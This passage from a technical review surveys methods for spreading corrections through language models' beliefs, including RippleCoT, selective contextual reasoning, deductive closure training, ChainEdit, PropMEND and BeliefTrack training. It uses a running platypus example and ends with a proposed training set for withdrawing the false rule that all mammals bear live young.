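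On 204 logic problems, accuracy rose from 63.7% to 68.1% for GPT-5.2 and from 42.2% to 49.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with four to five calls per problem instead of one. The instructions ruled out written reasoning, so the low starting scores don't measure the models' full ability. The check also covers only negation. A model that affirms "all mammals bear live young" and denies its negation would pass, even if it also says that the platypus is a mammal that lays eggs.

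*Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* (2026) uses Gibbs sampling to search for a set of answers that fit both the model's beliefs and each other. Gibbs sampling revises one answer at a time in light of the others. For the platypus, the method would ask the model about all mammals again with its platypus answers in the prompt. It would also ask about the platypus with the rule about mammals in the prompt, so either the rule or the platypus answers could change.

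None of these methods specifically checks a general claim against exceptions the model has already accepted. A simple check could run whenever a model is about to affirm a claim containing "all" or "every". The system would ask the model for possible exceptions, confirm each one separately, and then ask about the claim again with the confirmed exceptions in the prompt. This would take a few extra calls and would miss any exception the model failed to list.

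### Writing the correction into the prompt

If someone already knows the correction, the system can supply it. In the tests on RippleEdits, putting a new fact after "Imagine that" often worked better than changing the weights. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *RIPPLECOT*, added worked examples that show how to get from a new fact to its consequences. Each has four parts:

- New fact: the author of *Misery* is Richard Dawkins.
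- Question: what is the nationality of the author of *Misery*?
- Thought: the author is Richard Dawkins, and he is a citizen of the United Kingdom.
- Answer: British.

The prompt normally contains five such examples, followed by the real edit and question. On *MQuAKE*'s chained questions about invented edits, the small model Vicuna-7B scored 87.3%, up from 20.6% with "Imagine that" alone. GPT-4o scored 87.9%, compared with 79.1% when the prompt only told it to think step by step, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 75.8% to 85.2%. But on RippleEdits, GPT-J scored 47.5%, slightly below the 50.2% it reached with the editing method MEMIT.

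The examples make every prompt longer. Vicuna's score fell to 51.9% with one example instead of five, and rose only to 88.4% with 20. Zhao and colleagues took the standard examples from *MQuAKE* itself, so part of the gain may come from showing the model the test's format.

These examples all lead from one particular fact to another. An example for general claims could pair the fact that a certain metal is liquid at room temperature with the question "Are all metals solid at room temperature?" and an explanation of why the answer is no. Zhao and colleagues didn't try this, but it would be a fair test as long as the examples and the test questions used different rules.

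RippleCoT was mostly tested with the relevant edits already in the prompt or in a store of up to 3,000 edits. *Knowledge Updating?* (He, Song and Sun, 2025) focuses on finding the relevant edit. Its method, selective contextual reasoning, stores edits as sentences in an external memory. When a question arrives, a search program picks the sentences closest to it in meaning. The model then chooses the one that bears on the question and answers with that sentence in its prompt, or reports that none is relevant.

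He and colleagues compared this with ten editing methods after hundreds of successive edits. These are some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B on 839 edits to facts about popular subjects:

| Method | The edited question | The same question reworded | Unrelated answers kept | Consequences of the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 58.5% | 42.4% | 16.9% | 13.8% |
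| GRACE | 95.4% | 0.1% | 98.4% | 8.0% |
| Selective contextual reasoning | 92.4% | 83.6% | 98.0% | 35.3% |

The method needs no training, only a search and two calls to the model for each question. It did much better than the other methods on consequences, but still got only 26 to 49% of them right across three small models and two datasets. The instructions may have lowered its scores, because they told the model to answer "without any explanation", which prevented the kind of written reasoning that RippleCoT uses.

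General claims would be even harder for the search to handle, because a question about all mammals doesn't mention the platypus. Storing the correction as "the platypus, a mammal, lays eggs" would help. Storing "not all mammals bear live young" next to it would also help, but whoever wrote that sentence would have worked out by hand how the exception changes the general claim.

These repairs don't change the model's weights, so they disappear when the correction leaves the prompt or the system stops using its memory. A solver's repairs are temporary for the same reason. Leaving the weights unchanged makes a bad correction easy to remove and avoids the damage that weight edits do to other facts. But the system has to find and apply the correction again for every question it affects, including those that never mention the exception.

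## Training methods that spread a correction

A developer can avoid that repeated search by working out the consequences of a correction once and training the model on all of them. The consequences can come from the model itself or from a list of rules. The developer can also train the model to update better, so that later corrections spread further. Most tests of these methods cover only particular facts. One test does include single cases that refute general rules, but both the cases and the rules are in the prompt.

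### Consequences that the model writes itself

A model is usually better at working out what follows from a statement when the statement is in its prompt. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues use this ability to produce training data in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (2024). Their method has three steps:

1. Give the model a starting statement and have it write other statements that follow from it or contradict it.
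2. Find the most probable way to label all the statements true or false without breaking those relations.
3. Fine-tune the model on the statements labelled true.

In step 2, the model separately rates how likely each statement is to be true. The score for a set of labels is the product of the labels' probabilities, or zero if the labels are inconsistent. If the starting statement is true, everything it implies must be true and everything that contradicts it must be false.

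Suppose the starting statement is "the platypus, a mammal, lays eggs", which the model rates at 0.7. It then writes the implication "some mammals lay eggs" (0.4) and the contradiction "all mammals bear live young" (0.9). The best scores are:

- Accept the starting statement: 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.028
- Reject it: 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.162

The method would reject the platypus counterexample and train the model on the false rule. As with the solvers, the developer can prevent this by fixing the starting statement as true. Akyürek and colleagues do this when they update a model with new facts.

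That still might not correct the rule. When a model is updated, the training data contains only the new facts and their implications, so a refuted claim is left out and the model never learns that it is false. The fact-checking experiments handle this better because they include refuted claims as training examples, which ask the model to verify the claim and give "false" as the answer.

The model also has to generate the general claim. The prompt for contradictions calls for claims that look very similar to the original, so the model would probably produce "the platypus, a mammal, bears live young" and nothing about all mammals. The prompt for implications is more promising because one of its examples goes from Cleopatra's reign to the fact that Egypt had a female ruler, the same kind of step as going from the platypus to "some mammals lay eggs".

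All the tests used Llama-2-7B, an older model, so the scores may not apply to current models. The table's first two rows compare the method with ordinary prompting, and the other rows compare it with fine-tuning on the new statements alone.

| Test | Without the method | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Judging claims true or false | 71.7% | 83.5% |
| Calling both of two opposite claims true (lower is better) | 34.4% | 19.2% |
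| Chained questions after 10 edits | 0.7% | 30.0% |
| Chained questions after 1,000 edits | 4.1% | 15.4% |
| Naming a parent's child after learning who the child's parent is | 2.2% | 48.3% |

The opposite claims were pairs such as "Zendaya was raised in the US" and "Zendaya was raised in Scotland", so even this consistency test didn't pair a general rule with an exception to it.

The main risk is that the model trains on its own bad inferences. In a sample that Akyürek and colleagues read, only 30 to 36% of the statements the model wrote for edits followed strictly from the new fact, although 69 to 78% were plausible. When the model was told that the basketball player Chauncey Billups was associated with pesäpallo, a sport popular in Finland, it concluded that he was born in Finland. Of 100 statements from the fact-checking experiments, 74 were valid. When the model double-checked its inferences,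 it kept 33, of which 27 were valid. This raised the valid share from 74% to 82% but discarded 47 valid statements. From the platypus, a model could easily infer that "mammals lay eggs", and training on that would erase a true generic.

They also prove that a simple version of the method improves the answer to a question under certain conditions. Let p* be the minimum probability that the model gets a related question right. After training, the probability of a correct answer to the original question is at least

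p* × (average probability of a correct answer when the prompt includes a correct related answer)

If p* is 0.8, training is sure to help when the related answers raise the probability of a correct answer by more than a quarter, for example from 0.40 to above 0.50. A developer could check this for the platypus by asking the model about all mammals with and without the platypus in the prompt. If mentioning the platypus makes no difference to the model's answers about all mammals, training on what the model writes about the platypus is unlikely to help.

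### Moving inferences from the prompt into training

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues measured how much worse a model generalizes when it learns from fine-tuning instead of from its prompt. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, the same invented facts both ways. One dataset described fictional celebrities, always with the name before the description, and the test gave the description and asked for the name. The model was almost always right when the whole dataset was in its prompt, but almost always wrong after fine-tuning.

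To close the gap, the researchers had a model write inferences from the training texts, using two kinds of prompt, and added these to the fine-tuning data. The local prompt contains one sentence and an instruction to reword and reverse it. The global prompt contains the entire dataset, then one document, and an instruction to write what follows from that document together with the rest. With the added inferences, fine-tuning did about as well on the celebrities as putting the training texts in the prompt, and it did better in many other tests. The global prompt takes a lot of compute because the model has to process the whole dataset again for every document.

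These tests all check inferences from a general claim to the cases it covers. The largest dataset replaces the names of 110 real categories with nonsense words. If gruds (dogs) are abmes (mammals) and abmes are rony (warm-blooded), the model should infer that gruds are rony. When training gave only a category's parent, the model did poorly on everything the category should have inherited, and putting the data in the prompt barely helped. Another test used syllogisms and scored every conclusion of the forms "all", "some" and "no", but left out "some X are not Y", the form a counterexample takes.

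The global prompt also connects the training texts only to one another. If no text mentions that all mammals bear live young, the model has to recall the rule without help before it can detect the conflict. Akyürek and colleagues have a prompt that would suit this case better because it has the model list related facts it has already learned and then draw conclusions. On 10 edits, this prompt raised accuracy on chained questions from 20.0% to 41.7%.

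Lampinen and colleagues found that splitting the expanded documents into single sentences, each a separate training example, improved the results. They suggest that a model learns less from a sentence when the text before it makes it easy to predict. If an article describes the platypus and then adds the correction that not all mammals bear live young, the correction may be so predictable that training on it changes little.

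### Consequences from a list of rules

Letting the model write whatever seems to follow is risky, and a fixed list of rules gives more control. Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *ChainEdit*, build such a list from Wikidata and use it to extend each edit:

1. Look for chains of relations that often lead to the same answer as a single relation. A person's mother, for example, is often the spouse of the person's father.
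2. Ask the language model whether each candidate rule is true, usually true, sometimes true, false or uncertain, and keep those it grades "true" or "usually true".
3. When an edit matches a rule, ask the model for any missing fact. If the edit makes Carol the father of Alice, the model has to say who Carol's spouse is.
4. Edit the original fact and the derived ones together, so that Alice's mother changes too.

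The search produced 3,120 candidate rules, of which about 180 were kept. On Llama-3-8B, the rules raised MEMIT's score for logical generalization on RippleEdits from 18.6% to 58.7%. The success rate for the edits themselves fell from 99.8% to 90.0%, because MEMIT handles multiple edits to the same subject badly. A version of MEMIT that fixes this problem kept its success rate at 98% and still gained 42 points in logical generalization.

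Part of the gain comes from the test's design. RippleEdits also uses logical rules to decide which facts should change, and Dong and colleagues looked for rules about the same relations. A high score therefore shows that the two sets of rules agree, even where they are wrong. For example, the rule that the spouse of Alice's father is her mother fails if he has remarried.

ChainEdit makes the problem with counterexamples worse, because it applies "usually true" rules as if they had no exceptions. For example, the model graded as "usually true" a rule that a place is on the same continent as its country, which is false of Hawaii. It would probably give the same grade to a rule that animals reproduce the way their class does. If a developer then edited the model to classify a newly discovered egg-layer as a mammal, ChainEdit would add an edit saying that it bears live young.

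The method allows for some ambiguity. If an edit makes two people siblings, either person's father could change to match the other's, and the rule format can express both options so that a user can choose. But the format has no way to mark a rule as false. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss rules that hold only under certain conditions, which would include "mammals outside the monotremes bear live young". They also warn that the number of edits could grow exponentially as the list of rules gets longer.

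### Training the update itself

Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025), in *PropMEND*, don't write out the consequences of each new fact. They extend MEND, training its second network (a hypernetwork) to change the training step so that the consequences follow. Each round of training works like this:

1. Compute the gradient that would make the model more likely to produce a new fact, such as where an invented person was born.
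2. Have the hypernetwork modify that gradient, and update the model with the result.
3. Ask the updated model questions that depend on the fact, such as the currency of the person's native country.
4. Adjust the hypernetwork to make the right answers more likely.

The quantity it minimizes is

−c × (average log-probability of the right answers) + (change in answers to unrelated questions)

where c sets the balance between spreading the fact and leaving everything else alone. The original MEND asked only for rewordings of the new fact in step 3. When Liu and colleagues went back to rewordings in a smaller version of PropMEND, accuracy on dependent questions fell from 56.7% to 10.6%. The hypernetwork learned to spread facts only when its training rewarded that.

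The tests used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, with questions about things and relations that had or hadn't appeared in the hypernetwork's training. The last column shows results for a much larger hypernetwork trained on more data.

| Questions about | No edit | Fact in the prompt | PropMEND | Larger PropMEND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar things and relations | 8.0% | 63.1% | 64.0% | 98.5% |
| New things, familiar relations | 6.8% | 59.4% | 34.7% | 42.2% |
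| Familiar things, new relations | 10.5% | 58.6% | 33.3% | 42.9% |
| New things and new relations | 9.1% | 51.9% | 17.7% | 17.8% |

In the first row, PropMEND does as well as putting the fact in the prompt. In the last row, it answers less than a fifth of the questions correctly, and the larger version does no better. PropMEND seems to learn how particular kinds of fact spread, such as from a country to its currency, much more than it learns to draw conclusions in general.

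PropMEND could in principle be trained to propagate corrections upward, with an exception as the new fact and a question about the rule as the dependent question. Nobody has reported trying this, and the last row suggests that a hypernetwork trained on rules about animals might not help with rules about metals. The developer would also have to keep refuted rules out of the unrelated questions, or the second term would preserve them. The larger hypernetwork has 3.4 billion weights, more than twice as many as the model it edits. In preliminary tests, PropMEND also tended to make long answers worse.

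### Rewarding a model for changing or keeping its mind

Xu and colleagues trained models to revise conclusions with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded answers more likely. They used both tasks in their benchmark, BeliefTrack. One asks which candidate rules still fit a series of labelled examples, and the other asks which faults could explain the readings from an electrical circuit. A program works out the correct list at every turn, so no human has to score the answers. The reward is the overlap between the two lists:

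reward = items in both lists / items in either list

Suppose a counterexample refutes one of three candidate rules. The model gets a reward of 1 for listing exactly the other two, 2/3 for listing all three, and 1/2 for listing only one of the remaining two. For each prompt, the model produces several answers, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The training includes turns where the list should change because an earlier example was wrong and turns where it should stay the same because the new evidence is redundant.

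The table gives failure rates for Qwen3.5-9B on new rules, again counting any failure in three attempts.

| Training | Didn't keep a correct list | Didn't update after a correction | Misled by irrelevant remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 60.0% | 83.7% |
| None, but with instructions for tracking evidence | 49.0% | 69.0% | 81.4% |
| Circuit task | 31.0% | 34.0% | 41.9% |
| Rule task | 6.0% | 8.0% | 18.6% |

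Training helped the model update, but telling it how to track evidence didn't. Training on circuits also improved its answers about rules, which is better evidence of a general skill than PropMEND's results. The model became much harder to mislead with irrelevant remarks, such as appeals to authority, even though the training never included them. Its scores on standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge stayed about the same.

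Of these methods, this one comes closest to training upward propagation, because a single example can eliminate a general rule. It also provides the training in revision that Hase and colleagues say language models have lacked. But the rules are all in the prompt, and Xu and colleagues didn't test whether the model became more likely to give up a rule stored in its weights.

The reward also gives only a small penalty for keeping a refuted rule. If nine rules survive and the model lists all nine plus the refuted one, it still gets 0.9. A developer who cares about refuted rules should penalize them separately. Every rule in this task is strict, so one contrary case is enough to reject it. A model that applied this standard too broadly might also give up "birds fly" because of penguins, as the older chat models did. To prevent this, the training would need examples of generics that remain true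 despite exceptions.

### Which changes carry over

Even with the same method, some new facts spread more easily than others. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, looked for a way to predict which ones. They took something the models already knew, such as the continent each place is in, and assigned each continent an arbitrary animal, for example a crab for Europe. They then fine-tuned a model on sentences from an imaginary novel that give Paris a crab as its emblem but don't mention continents. If the new fact spreads, the model should give Munich a crab too.

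Before the fine-tuning, they trained a linear probe to predict a place's continent from the model's hidden state for the place's name. Across 70 relations like this one, the probe's accuracy correlated strongly with how often the fine-tuned model gave the right animal for new subjects, at 0.87 to 0.92 in each of 11 models with 2 to 27 billion weights. The model's ability to state the original fact was a weaker predictor, at 0.63 to 0.74. A model can therefore state a fact and still fail to generalize from it. The errors also support this, since wrong animals matched the probe's top predictions more often than the model's own.

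In this experiment, the model does generalize from cases, but it only has to learn a new pattern, not give up an old one. Mehri and Schütze also didn't vary how readable a relation was, so the correlation doesn't prove that readability causes the generalization. If it does, corrections could spread too far. A model that treats similar things alike might extend egg-laying from the platypus to echidnas, which is correct, but then also to otters, which don't lay eggs.

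In an October 2026 paper, Ye and colleagues point to a different predictor, the model's general ability. They edited four models with MEMIT and scored the answers to chained questions from 0 to 100 for agreement with the edit. The average score rose from 47 for the weakest model to about 60 for the strongest. Most individual answers scored either 100 or 0. After ROME edits to Qwen3.5-9B, 57% of answers scored 100 and 24% scored 0. When an answer was right, the model had usually stated the edited fact first and then reasoned from it. They also found that edited models do better when they can answer as chatbots.

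The two findings are compatible because the studies tested different kinds of answer. Mehri and Schütze scored a single word, so the model could not write out any reasoning and the connection had to be in its weights already. Ye and colleagues let the model write out the steps, so it could make the connection as it answered.

Ye and colleagues are sceptical of the other methods in this section. They argue that writing extra training data for every edit defeats the purpose of editing, which is to save resources, and that a hypernetwork needs good examples of updated models, which nobody has. They also show that lowering MEMIT's learning rate, which sets the size of each step, from 0.5 to 0.01 reduced unwanted changes more than a method designed for that purpose. When a correction doesn't spread, experimenters should check such settings before blaming the method.

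### A training set for the platypus

None of these studies supplies the data needed to teach a corrected rule, so the data set below is only a proposal. It is meant for a model that has learned the false rule that every mammal species bears live young.

| Part of the set | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The exception | How does the platypus reproduce? | It lays eggs. |
| Its class | Is the platypus a mammal? | Yes. |
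| The withdrawn universal | Does every species of mammal bear live young? | No. The platypus is a mammal, and it lays eggs. |
| The restricted rule | Does every species of mammal outside the monotremes bear live young? | Yes. |
| The statistical claim | Do most species of mammal bear live young? | Yes. |
| The generic | Is it fair to say that mammals bear live young? | Yes, as a generalization with a few exceptions. |
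| Unaffected mammals | Do otters lay eggs? | No, they bear live young. |
| An unaffected universal | Is every species of mammal a vertebrate? | Yes. |
| A false exception | Someone says that whales lay eggs. Is that an exception too? | No. Whales bear live young. |

The otter examples are meant to stop the model from concluding that other mammals lay eggs too. The vertebrate and whale examples are meant to keep it from learning to reject every sentence containing "every" or to accept every reported exception. The full set would need many versions of each question, with a balance of yes and no answers, and some longer tasks such as correcting a student's essay.

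Each question should be a separate training example, so that the model can't predict the withdrawn general claim from a preceding sentence about the platypus. Training should also reward only the answers. If it rewarded the questions too, the model would practise producing the false claim, and *Negation Neglect* suggests it might learn the claim despite the denial.

A model that passed after this training would have a correct rule about mammals, but it would have learned the rule directly. The same was true of RuleEdit-200, where supplying every form of a rule produced most of the improvement. To find out whether the training teaches upward propagation, an experimenter would need many rules:

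1. Collect several hundred obscure general claims that the model affirms and that have a real exception it doesn't know about.
2. For half of them, train the model on the full set of questions.
3. For the other half, train it only on the exception and its class.
4. Train a second copy of the model on only the exceptions and their classes, for all the claims.
5. Ask both copies about every claim in the second half, and about some universal claims that are true.

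If the first copy withdraws more of the refuted claims than the second and still affirms the true ones, it has learned something about revising rules beyond the examples. The second half should include subjects missing from the first, such as metals if the first half is about animals, because PropMEND's accuracy fell from 64% to 18% on new subjects.
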